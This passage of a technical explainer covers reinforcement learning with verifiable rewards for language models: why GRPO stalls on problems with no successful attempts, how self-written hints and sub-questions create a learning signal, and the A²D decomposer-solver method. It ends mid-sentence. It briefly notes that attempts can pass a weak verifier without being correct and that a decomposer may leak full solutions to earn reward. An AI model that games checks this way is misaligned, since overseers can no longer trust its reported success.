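# Training one language model to break problems down for itself and learn from the guided attempts

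## Why a model that learns from its own attempts stalls on hard problems

Large language models get much of their skill at mathematics and programming from practice. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The model can't learn this way from a problem it never gets right. Some recent training methods try to fix this by having the same model also write sub-questions, hints or easier problems for itself, and then using any successes that result for training.

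*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through a competition problem that asks for the sum of all number bases b greater than 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. A model that expands 97 wrongly may conclude that no such base exists, and every attempt that repeats the mistake will fail. Suppose the same model first writes two sub-questions: what are the two numerals as expressions in b, and what remains after subtracting a multiple of one from the other to eliminate b? The expressions are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and 9b + 7 − 9(b + 7) = −56, so b + 7 must divide 56. Since b is above 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so the bases are 21 and 49 and their sum is 70. The checking program accepts 70. Training then deletes the two sub-questions from the prompt and adjusts the model to make it more likely to write the same solution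 from the problem alone. Nobody supplies sub-questions at test time, so they are useful only if the model keeps the improvement without them.

Real sub-questions can be much vaguer. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write sub-questions. For a problem about 50 students and two school clubs, it produced sub-questions that were, roughly, how set theory might apply and how to turn the conditions into equations. The role that breaks a problem down is called the decomposer, and the role that answers the original problem is called the solver or, in some papers, the reasoner.

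### Practice with a checker

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented language model, named this kind of practice reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to a score, called the reward, for what it did. In the older method of learning from human feedback, the score came from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. In *Tulu 3*'s experiments, adding the second network's scores to the verifier's made results noisier and, on average, worse.

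*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the main attraction of such a check is that there is no flawed reward network for the model to exploit. An attempt can still pass the check without being right, for instance when the tests cover too little. In mathematics, this usually means reaching the correct final number through bad reasoning.

Both Liao's and Chen's groups run RLVR with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go, and compares the actual reward with that estimate. GRPO does without the extra network and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. One round goes like this:

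1. Draw a problem with a known answer from the training set.
2. Have the current model write a group of complete attempts, or rollouts. DeepSeekMath used 64 per problem, Chen and colleagues 32, Liao and colleagues mostly 8.
3. Run the verifier on each rollout. A correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
4. Convert each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse that rollout did than its group.
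5. Raise the probability of every token (word fragment) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower it in the others, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and many versions add a penalty, the KL term, for straying far from a reference copy of the model.

The advantage of rollout i in a group of G is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

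$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states it in this form, with the 0-or-1 reward. The original DeepSeekMath runs scored rollouts with a learned reward network, whose graded scores rarely tie exactly. Rewards limited to 0 and 1 often tie, and these ties lead to the stall on hard problems.

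Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. With a single success the figures are +2.65 and −0.38. The division by the standard deviation is responsible for the larger push: as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, it inflates the advantages on problems where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A lone success on a hard problem therefore gets a stronger upward push than a success in any more successful group of eight. (A lone failure among seven successes gets an equally strong push downwards.)

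If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and so is the numerator of every advantage. (The standard deviation is also 0, which is why implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) Each term in the update is multiplied by an advantage of 0, so the terms sum to 0. A KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the model back towards the reference copy, but it carries no information about the problem. The advantages are also 0 when all eight rollouts succeed, but that matters less because the model has little left to learn from the problem. Zero-reward problems, where every sampled rollout fails, do more damage because the model still has much to learn from them. A single success among the eight would get the strongest upward push, so help that produces even an occasional success could change what the model learns.

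The share of problems a model never solves in training depends heavily on the model. Liao and colleagues trained three small models with ordinary GRPO on the same problems. Llama-3.2-3B never produced a correct rollout for 40.2% of them during the whole run. The share was 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. But Qwen3-4B also stalls when the problems are harder. The same group collected about 4,500 problems that had never yielded a correct rollout in training and ran GRPO for Qwen3-4B on only those, with 32 rollouts per problem. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks went from 53.3% to 54.1%, and it fell as training went on, which they attributed to overfitting on the few problems the model could solve.

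Some remedies take less work than writing hints. One is to skip groups whose attempts all get the same score and draw other problems, but as Liao and colleagues note, this tilts training towards easier material. Another is to sample more attempts per problem. Chen and colleagues doubled the group from 32 rollouts to 64, and the average over eight benchmarks barely moved, going from 23.4% to 23.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 14.0% to 14.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. Doubling is a small test, but the result suggests that the models needed more than a few extra attempts to find the missing successes.

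### What a performance limit can mean

Eight failures in a row do not show that a model is unable to solve a problem. The standard way of asking the question is pass@k, which *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) defines, for code, as the probability that at least one of k samples passes all the tests. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Researchers estimate the figure by drawing n samples, with n at least k, counting the c correct ones, and computing the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

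$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

They then average over the problems in a benchmark. If a model gets a problem right in 2 of 200 samples, its pass@1 is 1%, its pass@8 is about 8%, and its pass@100 is about 75%. Plugging the measured accuracy into 1 − (1 − p)^k would put pass@100 at 63%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the estimator, reports that this shortcut consistently gives values that are too low.

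"Performance limit", a phrase that turns up often in this literature, can stand for at least three conditions:

- Low accuracy. The model solves the problem now and then, and training has to make the success regular. GRPO can do this unaided, since successes do turn up in its groups.
- No success in k tries, for some stated k. Solutions may be within the model's reach, but sampling at that budget does not find them. If k is the size of the training group, GRPO has nothing to work with, and a hint that brings one solution into view might be enough.
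- No success at any k. Here the model lacks something, and sampling longer will not supply it.

Nobody can strictly verify the last condition. Two hundred failures in a row rule out a success rate above roughly 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence, but not a rate of one in ten thousand. A model that samples freely also gives every possible text some tiny probability, and it can guess an answer that is a short whole number. In practice, "any k" has to mean any k that someone has the compute to run.

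Chen and colleagues want a decomposer and a solver from the same starting model to reinforce each other and so surpass the model's "reasoning performance limits". They cite several studies that found RLVR struggles to raise the upper bound of performance, though others dispute this finding. Their motivating evidence is that an untrained model reached higher pass@k when its prompt included sub-questions, and they infer that it already had the knowledge but failed to combine it. If so, the model was limited by search, the middle condition in the list. However, their main results are average accuracies (pass@1), which can rise substantially without any change in the set of problems the model could ever solve.

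### What the model writes, and from what

The decomposer writes sub-questions using only the problem, which the solver also reads, so any insight in them must come from the decomposer's own weights. If the sub-questions help, the model already had something useful that it was failing to use.

A gain from hints drawn from a solution is weaker evidence that a model can improve by itself, even when the same model words the hints. In Liao and colleagues' method, the model reads a complete reference solution and compresses it into a hint at one of three strengths, leaving out the final answer. For the number-base problem, the weakest hint recommends rewriting both numerals in terms of b and turning the condition into one about a simple expression. The strongest gives b + 7 and 9b + 7 outright and shows the subtraction that removes b. The reference solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger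 model, so a good part of the hints' content did not originate with the model that wrote them.

A model can also write easier problems related to the one it cannot solve and train on those before it returns to the original. These new problems have no stored answers, so training on them requires another way to check the model's attempts. Sub-questions and hints avoid this difficulty because they lead back to the original problem, whose stored answer the verifier can use to judge the final attempt.

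The methods above start from a given problem that the model fails, but another kind of training uses no given problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes loops such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which a proposer invents problems and a solver tries them, with no human-written tasks. In R-Zero, the proposer aims for problems at the edge of what the solver can currently do. These loops resemble methods that write practice problems, and papers on one often cite the other, but the loops have no fixed target. High scores within a loop show only that the solver can handle the problems the proposer happened to generate. A method that starts from a given hard problem can be tested more directly by checking whether the model can now solve that problem.

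### Earlier versions of the idea

Training a model on what it can do with a problem in pieces goes back to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which had a different motivation. It addressed tasks that no person can demonstrate or judge directly, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. In the proposed method, iterated amplification, a person splits the question into parts (cost, usefulness, risks), copies of the current model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer in one go, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next, harder question, and the cycle repeats. People can supervise the training because each step gives them only pieces small enough to handle. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes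 the core of the method as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who can consult that model, and pairs it with a safeguard in which the human, with the model's help, inspects the model during training.

Christiano and colleagues tested a much more modest version of the proposal, using five algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program in place of the person who would split up the questions. One puzzle was to apply a shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times, which the program splits by requesting the result of half as many applications and applying that result twice. The model learned the puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the true answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per puzzle, while ordinary supervised training used tens of millions of labelled examples. They acknowledge that the experiments give no evidence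 on whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

Two of its remarks are still relevant. One is that a sophisticated enough model might take over finding useful sub-questions, which is what a decomposer now does. The other is that, with an outside measure of quality, a human would not need to propose the decomposition, since the system could search for whatever worked. Methods built on RLVR have such a measure, the known answer, but they still decompose problems because the search finds nothing that works on hard ones. These methods have mostly dropped the older concern with supervision.

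*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) used decomposition only when the model was answering. A prompt with a few worked examples gets the model to list simpler sub-problems, and further prompts have it solve them in order, each with the earlier answers in view. On a toy task, joining the last letters of twelve words, accuracy was 74.0%, against 31.8% when the model reasoned step by step without first splitting the problem. On SCAN, a test of turning commands into action sequences, accuracy was 99.7% against 16.2% on commands that need longer sequences than those in the training set. The same model could therefore solve in parts a task that it failed as a whole, at least where the parts are obvious and people have written examples of how to split it. Because the method involves no training, the model loses this improvement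 when the prompt is removed.

In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), a model writes out its reasoning for each question, trains on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and then repeats the cycle. Zelikman and colleagues found that the loop eventually stopped solving new problems because, as in GRPO, a failed problem contributes no training signal. To fix this, they showed the model the correct answer and had it write reasoning that leads there. They then trained it on that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt, as though the model had solved the problem without help. Chen and colleagues do much the same, but give the model sub-questions instead of the answer.

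With GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, the fix raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense from 68.8% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model thirty times larger. On two-digit addition, one round raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%. But with five options, a guess is right a fifth of the time, so poor reasoning also gets into the training data, and *STaR* left filtering it out as an open problem. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, reports that this sort of training often damages calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

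On grade-school word problems, the study's closest task to competition mathematics, showing the model the answer raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Just 0.5% of the training set entered the data this way. Zelikman and colleagues do not explain the difference. Plausibly, a final number gives almost no information about the several steps that lead to it, and a model that cannot find those steps unaided may need guidance on the steps themselves.

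## Theory of when hints produce a learning signal

A hint gets GRPO moving on a stalled problem only if it leads to a group in which some rollouts succeed and others fail. The chance of such a mixed group is easy to work out. Let p be the probability that a single rollout succeeds, and let the G rollouts in a group be independent. They all fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G, which leaves

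$$u(p) = 1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

Liao and colleagues describe u(p) as the chance that a gate opens. The comparison fits because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the average squared advantage 1 in any mixed group (ignoring the small constant in the denominator), while in a uniform group it is 0. By that measure, one success in eight produces as large an update as four in eight, so the learning signal depends on how often mixed groups occur.

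For small p, u(p) is roughly Gp. The slope of u(p) is G[(1 − p)^(G−1) − p^(G−1)], which is positive below p = 1/2 and negative above it. The peak is therefore at p = 1/2, so a hint can be too weak, leaving p below 1/2, or too strong, pushing p above it.

If a problem needs four choices and the solver gets each one right one time in six, it succeeds unaided with probability 1/1296. With eight rollouts, u is about 0.6%, so roughly one in 160 visits to the problem produces a mixed group. A hint that supplies two of the choices raises p to 1/36 and u to about 20%. Supplying a third raises u to 77%. If the hint supplies all four, every rollout succeeds and the signal disappears. The table shows u for eight rollouts as the solver gets better at the individual choices.

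| Chance of getting each choice right | No hint | Two choices supplied | Three supplied | All four supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.6% | 20% | 77% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 40% | 90% | 99% | 0% |
| 5/6 | 99% | 95% | 77% | 0% |

The three-choice hint is the best one for the weakest solver but worse than no hint for the strongest. Liao and colleagues prove more generally that the best distribution of hints depends on the current solver, so they have the model rewrite its hints during training. The hints only need to match the solver's ability roughly, because with eight rollouts, any success rate between a quarter and three quarters gives a group with both successes and failures about 90% of the time or more.

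Hints that vary widely in how much they help do badly by this measure. Suppose half the hints give away the solution and half don't help at all. The average success rate is 1/2, but when a group shares one hint, its rollouts almost always all succeed or all fail. Liao and colleagues cite this effect as a reason to draw a single hint per problem and use it for the whole group. The effect doesn't quite support that choice, because if every rollout drew its own hint, the group would contain both successes and failures 99% of the time. But the successful rollouts would then be the ones that drew the revealing hints, and the solver would learn little about the problem.

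### From success with a hint to success without one

All of these figures describe a solver that can see the hint, which it can't do at test time. Liao and colleagues keep the hint in the prompt when they compute the update, because the solver wrote its rollouts with the hint there. If they delete it at that point, the update no longer matches the process that produced the rollouts, and they describe training as markedly less stable. Keeping the hint means that the update makes a solution more likely given both the problem and the hint. Any improvement on the problem alone has to come through the shared weights, and u(p) does not measure whether it does.

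Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, try to measure how likely that is. Their example is a solver that fails to simplify an expression. A suggestion to try factoring is something it might have thought of itself, whereas a hint that states the factorisation of x² − 5x + 6 does the step for it. They define the hint reliance of a rollout as the log of its probability with the hint minus the log of its probability without. Averaging this over the correct hinted rollouts gives ρ, and they prove that

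$$\rho = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \ge p_h\,e^{-\rho}$$

Here p_h is the success rate with the hint and p is the rate without it. The last term of the identity is never negative and measures how much the correct solutions differ between the two cases. So when reliance is low, the success rate without the hint can't be far below the rate with it.

The bound compares two success rates of the same model before any update, so it can't show that training will raise p. It also implies that ρ is at least log(p_h/p), so a hint that greatly raises the success rate can't have low reliance. In the four-choice problem, the two-choice hint multiplies the success rate by 36, so its reliance is at least 3.6 whatever its wording. Reliance is more useful for choosing between hints that help equally, since it is then lowest for the hint whose correct solutions look most like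 those the solver might write alone. Xia and colleagues reward their hint-writing model with u multiplied by a factor that shrinks as reliance grows. They first divide reliance by the length of the rollout, and the bound doesn't directly apply to that version.

### Which steps a final-answer reward reinforces

Even without a hint, a mixed group can produce a useless update, because the verifier grades only the final answer and the update reinforces every step of a successful rollout, including the wrong ones. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study when such training still finds the correct steps. In their model, the solver already has a fixed menu of operations and picks one at each of S steps. Training resamples until it finds a success and then reinforces it, so the analysis leaves out how many attempts a success takes,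 which is the whole difficulty in a zero-reward problem.

The result turns on a quantity they call the task-advantage ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the solver picks this operation at this step})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{it picks something else})}$$

The expected push towards an operation is proportional to 1 minus the inverse of this ratio, so training reinforces the operation when the ratio is above 1 and suppresses it when it is below 1.

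Suppose that at every step the correct operation has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong one has a ratio below 1, and that this stays true as the solver improves. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training then reaches any chosen accuracy in a number of updates that grows with S², apart from a logarithmic factor. The number also grows with 1 + 1/α and rises steeply if the solver starts with a low chance of picking the correct operations. Long solutions are not necessarily a problem in themselves. For example, if each wrong step halves the chance of a correct final answer, the correct choice has a ratio of at least 2 at any length.

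Their bad case is parity. The input is d bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the bits in some hidden subset. For each bit in turn, the solver decides whether to multiply it in or skip it. Any wrong subset still gives the right answer half the time, so a correct decision about one bit makes a difference only if the other d − 1 decisions are also correct. For a solver choosing at random, the probability of this is 1/2^(d−1), which is also the value of α. With 20 bits it is about one in 524,000, and the number of updates needed grows exponentially with d.

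In the parity problem, u(p) is high even though the updates hold almost no information about which decisions were right. The success rate is close to 1/2, where u peaks, so nearly every group of eight is mixed. In the four-choice problem, by contrast, one wrong choice ruins the attempt, so any success identifies four correct choices, but successes are very rare. A hint could help with both problems, for different reasons. By the same calculation as before, a parity hint that settles all but k of the bits leaves an advantage of 1/2^(k−1), and with one bit left the ratio is 2.

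The outcome can also depend on the starting model. Barzilai and colleagues construct a two-step task in which two correct choices always succeed, two wrong choices succeed on half the inputs, and one of each always fails. Let q be the probability that the solver chooses correctly at each step. A correct first choice then leads to success with probability q, and a wrong one with probability (1 − q)/2. The ratio of these probabilities, 2q/(1 − q), exceeds 1 only if q is above 1/3. A solver that starts above this threshold reaches perfect accuracy, while one that starts below it settles on the two wrong choices and stays at 50%, even though it could represent the correct ones.

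### The claim that rewarding the answer also favours correct sub-answers

This matters for training with sub-questions, because nobody has stored answers to them. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, train one model to split a problem, answer the parts in order and then answer the original, and their verifier checks only the last of these. To justify this they offer a lemma. Let s_i be 1 if the solver answers sub-question i correctly and 0 if not, and let C be the same for the original problem. Then

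$$\operatorname{Cov}(s_i,\,C)\ge 0$$

The lemma means that successful rollouts contain correct sub-answers at least as often as rollouts in general do, so rewarding final success should also favour correct sub-answers. For any sub-question the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, the covariance is positive exactly when the task-advantage ratio of a correct sub-answer is above 1. The lemma therefore amounts to claiming that this ratio is never below 1.

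The proof makes the causal assumption that the sub-answers determine how likely the final answer is to be correct. It also assumes monotonicity, meaning that getting one more sub-answer right never lowers that likelihood if the others stay the same. It then argues that the final answer is more likely to be correct when sub-answer i is correct (s_i = 1). But in actual rollouts the other sub-answers may differ too, and monotonicity doesn't cover that case.

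Suppose the solver always gets exactly one of two sub-questions right, each half the time. It reaches the correct final answer 20% of the time when the first is right and 80% of the time when the second is right. Both assumptions can hold here. But the solver gets the first sub-question right in half of all rollouts and only a fifth of the successful ones. The covariance between getting it right and reaching the correct final answer is therefore 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, so training would discourage correct answers to the first sub-question. This could happen if rollouts have a length limit and work on one sub-question leaves too little room for the other.

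The lemma does hold if the sub-answers are independent, or if correct ones tend to occur together. The second condition seems plausible for parts solved in sequence, where an early mistake spoils what follows. The lemma can still fail in other ways:

- Two mistakes may cancel. The two-step task above breaks monotonicity like this, since correcting one of two wrong choices turns a 50% chance into certain failure.
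- The solver may ignore the sub-questions and solve the problem its own way, so that the causal assumption fails. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, only 42.6% of the trained model's outputs explicitly answered every sub-question.
- If every rollout fails, C is always 0 and so is the covariance. The lemma allows zero, but then the reward teaches nothing about the parts.

So the lemma is a reasonable guide to the direction of training on many problems, but it sets no minimum size for the effect. In a parity-like problem, the effect could be far too small to detect.

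### How the spread of difficulty produces plateaus and jumps

A training set contains many problems, and what the solver learns on one can bring another within reach. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse this for a small transformer that can already carry out any single step and has to learn to chain L of them. Each problem gives a starting state and a list of operations, and the reward is 1 if the final state is right. Let Δ be the margin by which the model prefers the correct next state to an unrelated one. They show that the expected reward is roughly Δ^L, apart from lucky guesses, and that the learning signal is proportional to

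$$\Delta^{L}(1-\Delta)$$

If Δ is 0.9, the first factor is 0.59 for a 5-step problem, 0.21 for 15 steps and under 0.01 for 45. In the model the differences are even larger, because longer problems also begin with a smaller Δ. An untrained model gets an exponentially small signal from long problems, so training on those alone makes no progress. Supervised training that grades each step doesn't have this difficulty.

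The second factor, 1 − Δ, shrinks as the model masters a given length. If the lengths in the training set are close together, longer problems begin to produce a signal while shorter ones still do, and the model progresses steadily from one length to the next. If the lengths are far apart, the shorter problems almost stop producing a signal before the longer ones can start. Accuracy on the longer problems then stays near zero for a long time, but once it becomes visible (1% in the theorem), it rises quickly to 99%. A flat reward curve may therefore hide progress, because the model is still becoming more reliable at single steps.

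Huang, Wen and colleagues also ran GRPO on multiplication. Qwen2.5-1.5B passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained on only three-digit or only four-digit numbers, but when trained on only five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. When the training set mixed closely spaced lengths, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the previous one. With wide gaps between lengths, accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero throughout training. These last runs fit the predicted plateau, but they can't show whether accuracy would have jumped with more training.

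On this account, hints and easier problems could work by filling gaps in the range of difficulty. A hint that supplies half the steps turns a long problem into a shorter one of the same kind. However, the theory varies only the length of problems, and the paper points out that hard problems may also require rare skills that the easy ones never exercise. Adding more intermediate problems of the same type wouldn't teach those skills.

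### Where new information can enter

None of this explains where a better solver's knowledge comes from. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a model can't gain information about the world by processing its own outputs, including sub-questions it writes from the problem alone. Besides the problems themselves, a loop with two roles has three possible sources of new information.

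The verifier's yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information per rollout, and only when success and failure are equally likely. With a success rate of 1/1296, the average is about 0.009 bits per rollout, or 0.07 for a group of eight. Showing the model the known answer, as in STaR, provides more, but an answer between 0 and 999 contains at most ten bits. A reference solution can run to thousands of words and includes the intermediate steps, so hints drawn from one can provide far more information than the verifier or the answer alone.

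Learning also depends on the verifier's accuracy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of RLVR with an unreliable verifier, finds that training drives accuracy to zero if the verifier accepts wrong attempts more readily than right ones. If it accepts both equally readily, the updates have no direction. Even with a good verifier, a success probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because there are no correct attempts to reinforce. The paper concludes that RLVR can't reliably extend a model beyond the solutions it already has some chance of producing.

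That conclusion is about training on a prompt without a hint. Training on successful attempts at the hinted prompt, or at a similar problem, can change weights that the model also uses for the original problem. Experiments are needed to determine whether this effect is large enough to matter.

### Sharpening, and the gap between generating and checking

A model can make better use of what it already has without new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. The model scores its own responses by some measure of its certainty, and training shifts probability towards the highest-scoring ones. In the simplest version, the score is the probability that the original model gives to the whole response. Finding the most likely response can be computationally very hard, even though computing the probability of a given response is easy.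 The model may therefore contain a good answer that ordinary sampling rarely produces. If the model is trained on the most likely of many sampled responses, it doesn't have to repeat the search every time.

This works only if the responses the model rates highest are also the better ones. Huang, Block and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 responses per problem and keeping the most likely one, which often beat the usual method of picking the most likely word at each step. If a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, the same procedure would reinforce the error.

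They also prove that any method that only samples responses and observes their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to the coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely response. If that probability is 1/1296 for every prompt, the coefficient is 1296. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses can avoid this requirement when the set of possible models has a helpful structure. Ordinary GRPO has no such bonus, but a hint partly serves the same purpose by steering the sampling towards responses that the model would otherwise rarely produce.

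*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model can gain from its own judgement. Each model wrote 128 responses to a problem, graded them itself and kept those it rated well. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the responses it kept minus the accuracy of all of them. If 40% of a model's responses are right and 50% of those it keeps are right, the gap is 10 percentage points.

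The size of the gap depends on the task. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, but its gap was at most 0.3 points, presumably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles it was right only 9% of the time but had a gap of 17 points. The smaller Qwen2 models had almost no gap on sudoku, although checking a finished grid is simple in principle. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of grading and training on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the models had become more consistent but lost some of their rarer correct answers.

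If a verifier has the known answers and makes no mistakes, every response it keeps is correct, and the gap on a problem is 1 − p as long as there is at least one success to keep. The potential gain is largest on problems the solver almost always fails, and zero on those it always fails. Song and colleagues didn't study decomposition, but by analogy, sub-questions draw on the gap between what the model solves with its own sub-questions and what it solves without them. On this view, training can transfer at most that difference to the unaided solver, after which the loop needs a better decomposer to improve the solver further.

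Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn the idea of a gap into a model of whole training runs. They track the uncertainty of the model's ordinary responses, U_s, and of those it selects as best, U_v, and assume that

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E$$

where E grows with the difference between the two and α is larger than β. Ordinary responses then catch up with the selected ones, and if E is roughly linear in the gap, both curves level off exponentially at a limit. Help from outside in the selection step can improve the limit, and it matters little at what stage of training the help arrives. Sun and colleagues chose these equations by analogy with potential energy in physics and fitted them to training runs, having judged a derivation from the workings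 of the network intractable. The curves fit well, but what they describe is mainly the model's uncertainty. A solver that grew steadily more confident in wrong answers could follow the same path.

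## Training a decomposer first and a solver second

Chen and colleagues' method, Adaptive Ability Decomposing (A²D), starts with two copies of the same model and trains them one after the other. The first copy learns to write sub-questions, then writes them for every problem in the training set. The second learns to solve the problems, with the sub-questions available when it struggles. The copies share no weights once training begins, so the decomposer and solver are "one model" only in that they start out identical. The only outside information A²D needs is the final answer to each problem, so it requires no worked solutions or stronger model.

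### Rewarding sub-questions that lead to an answer

The decomposer's prompt asks it to break a problem into sub-questions, each between a pair of tags, without giving any reasoning steps or solution. Each decomposition then gets a score:

1. A few rules check the format. The text must begin with the opening tag and be longer than ten characters, and no sub-question may contain more than one opening tag. The format reward R_F is 1 if the text passes and 0 if it doesn't.
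2. A proxy solver reads the problem together with the sub-questions and makes k attempts. The proxy is another copy of the starting model, and its weights stay fixed.
3. The verifier checks the attempts. The quality reward R_Q is 1 if at least one of them is correct.
4. The decomposer's reward is R_F × R_Q, and an RLVR update makes the rewarded decompositions more likely.

Because R_Q is a pass@k reward, the decomposer has less incentive to reveal the solution. If the sub-questions let the proxy succeed on a fraction s of its attempts, the expected value of R_Q is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With eight attempts, that is 94% when s is 0.3 and over 99% when s is 0.5. A decomposer that gets the proxy to succeed a third of the time therefore has little to gain from being more explicit. Under a pass@1 reward, whose expected value is s, it could triple its score by writing out the whole solution.

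R_Q doesn't depend on how the proxy would have done without the sub-questions. On an easy problem, any well-formed text earns the reward. If the proxy fails no matter which sub-questions it gets, every decomposition earns 0, and the decomposer has the same zero-reward problem as the solver. The decomposer can learn only from problems where the choice of sub-questions affects whether the proxy finds an answer, so it learns least from the hardest problems, where the solver most needs help.

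Chen and colleagues tested this training by giving sub-questions from different decomposers to the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measuring its pass@k on four benchmarks. The average was 34.2% with an untrained decomposer and 38.2% with the trained one. Training the decomposer without the format reward lowered the average to 36.5%, and also replacing the pass@k reward with a pass@1 reward lowered it to 35.3%.

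The paper's example of the difference is the problem about school clubs. In a class of 50 students, 28 take part in MATHCOUNTS (a mathematics competition), 21 are in the science club and 6 do neither, and the task is to find how many do both. The trained decomposer writes the two general sub-questions given earlier, on applying set theory and setting up equations. The version trained with pass@1 and no format reward writes an opening tag and then just solves the problem. It subtracts 6 from 50 to get 44 students in at least one activity, adds 28 and 21 to get 49, and concludes that 49 − 44 = 5 students do both.

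Chen and colleagues attribute the worked solution to the pass@1 reward, and the reasoning about s supports this. But the version in the example also lacks the format reward, and they show no output from the version that lost only the format reward. They also searched the trained decomposer's output on four benchmarks for phrases such as "Answer is" and found none. This is weak evidence that it never reveals answers, because a search for "Answer is" would also miss the worked solution above, which states that the number of students "is 5".

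The two sub-questions in the good example name a method, but the solver still has to do all the work. They are hardly a decomposition in the usual sense, because neither has an answer that the solver could compute and then use, and both would fit almost any problem about overlapping groups. The trained decomposer writes an average of about two sub-questions per problem, in 50 to 60 tokens total, so it can't be giving the solver much detail.

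### Training the solver with the sub-questions removed

The decomposer annotates the training set with sub-questions once. The solver then starts from the original model and writes two groups of attempts at each problem, one without the sub-questions and one with them as tips. The attempts without tips go into an ordinary RLVR update. If their mean reward falls below a set threshold, the solver also learns from the successful attempts with tips.

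It does so through an in-context distillation loss. In ordinary distillation, one model learns to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Here the solver imitates itself with extra text in its prompt. If Y⁺ is the set of successful guided solutions and x is the problem without sub-questions, then, apart from how the loss averages over solutions and tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDL}}(\theta)=-\sum_{y\in Y^+}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

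Minimising this makes the solver more likely to write the same solutions when nobody has given it the tips. The combined loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathcal{J}_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDL}}(\theta)$$

where J is the RLVR objective on the unguided attempts and λ is the relative weight of the imitation (a plain sum has λ = 1). When a problem has reward 0 on every unguided attempt, the first term contributes nothing and the second is the only source of learning.

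A cap limits how many guided solutions enter the loss, so that imitation adds to the solver's own exploration without replacing it. The threshold also limits imitation, by excluding problems that the solver can already handle. Chen and colleagues also change the prompt used for imitation, replacing the usual instruction to reason step by step with a suggestion to try different approaches to find the solution. They intend the varied prompts to soften the influence of outside guidance on the model. Plausibly, the solver associates the imitated solutions partly with the unusual wording, so its behaviour on the ordinary prompt changes less.

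The loss has a close connection with the success rate that matters. Let Q be the distribution of guided successes on a problem, P the distribution of unguided successes, and p the chance of succeeding without the sub-questions. The average loss per solution is then

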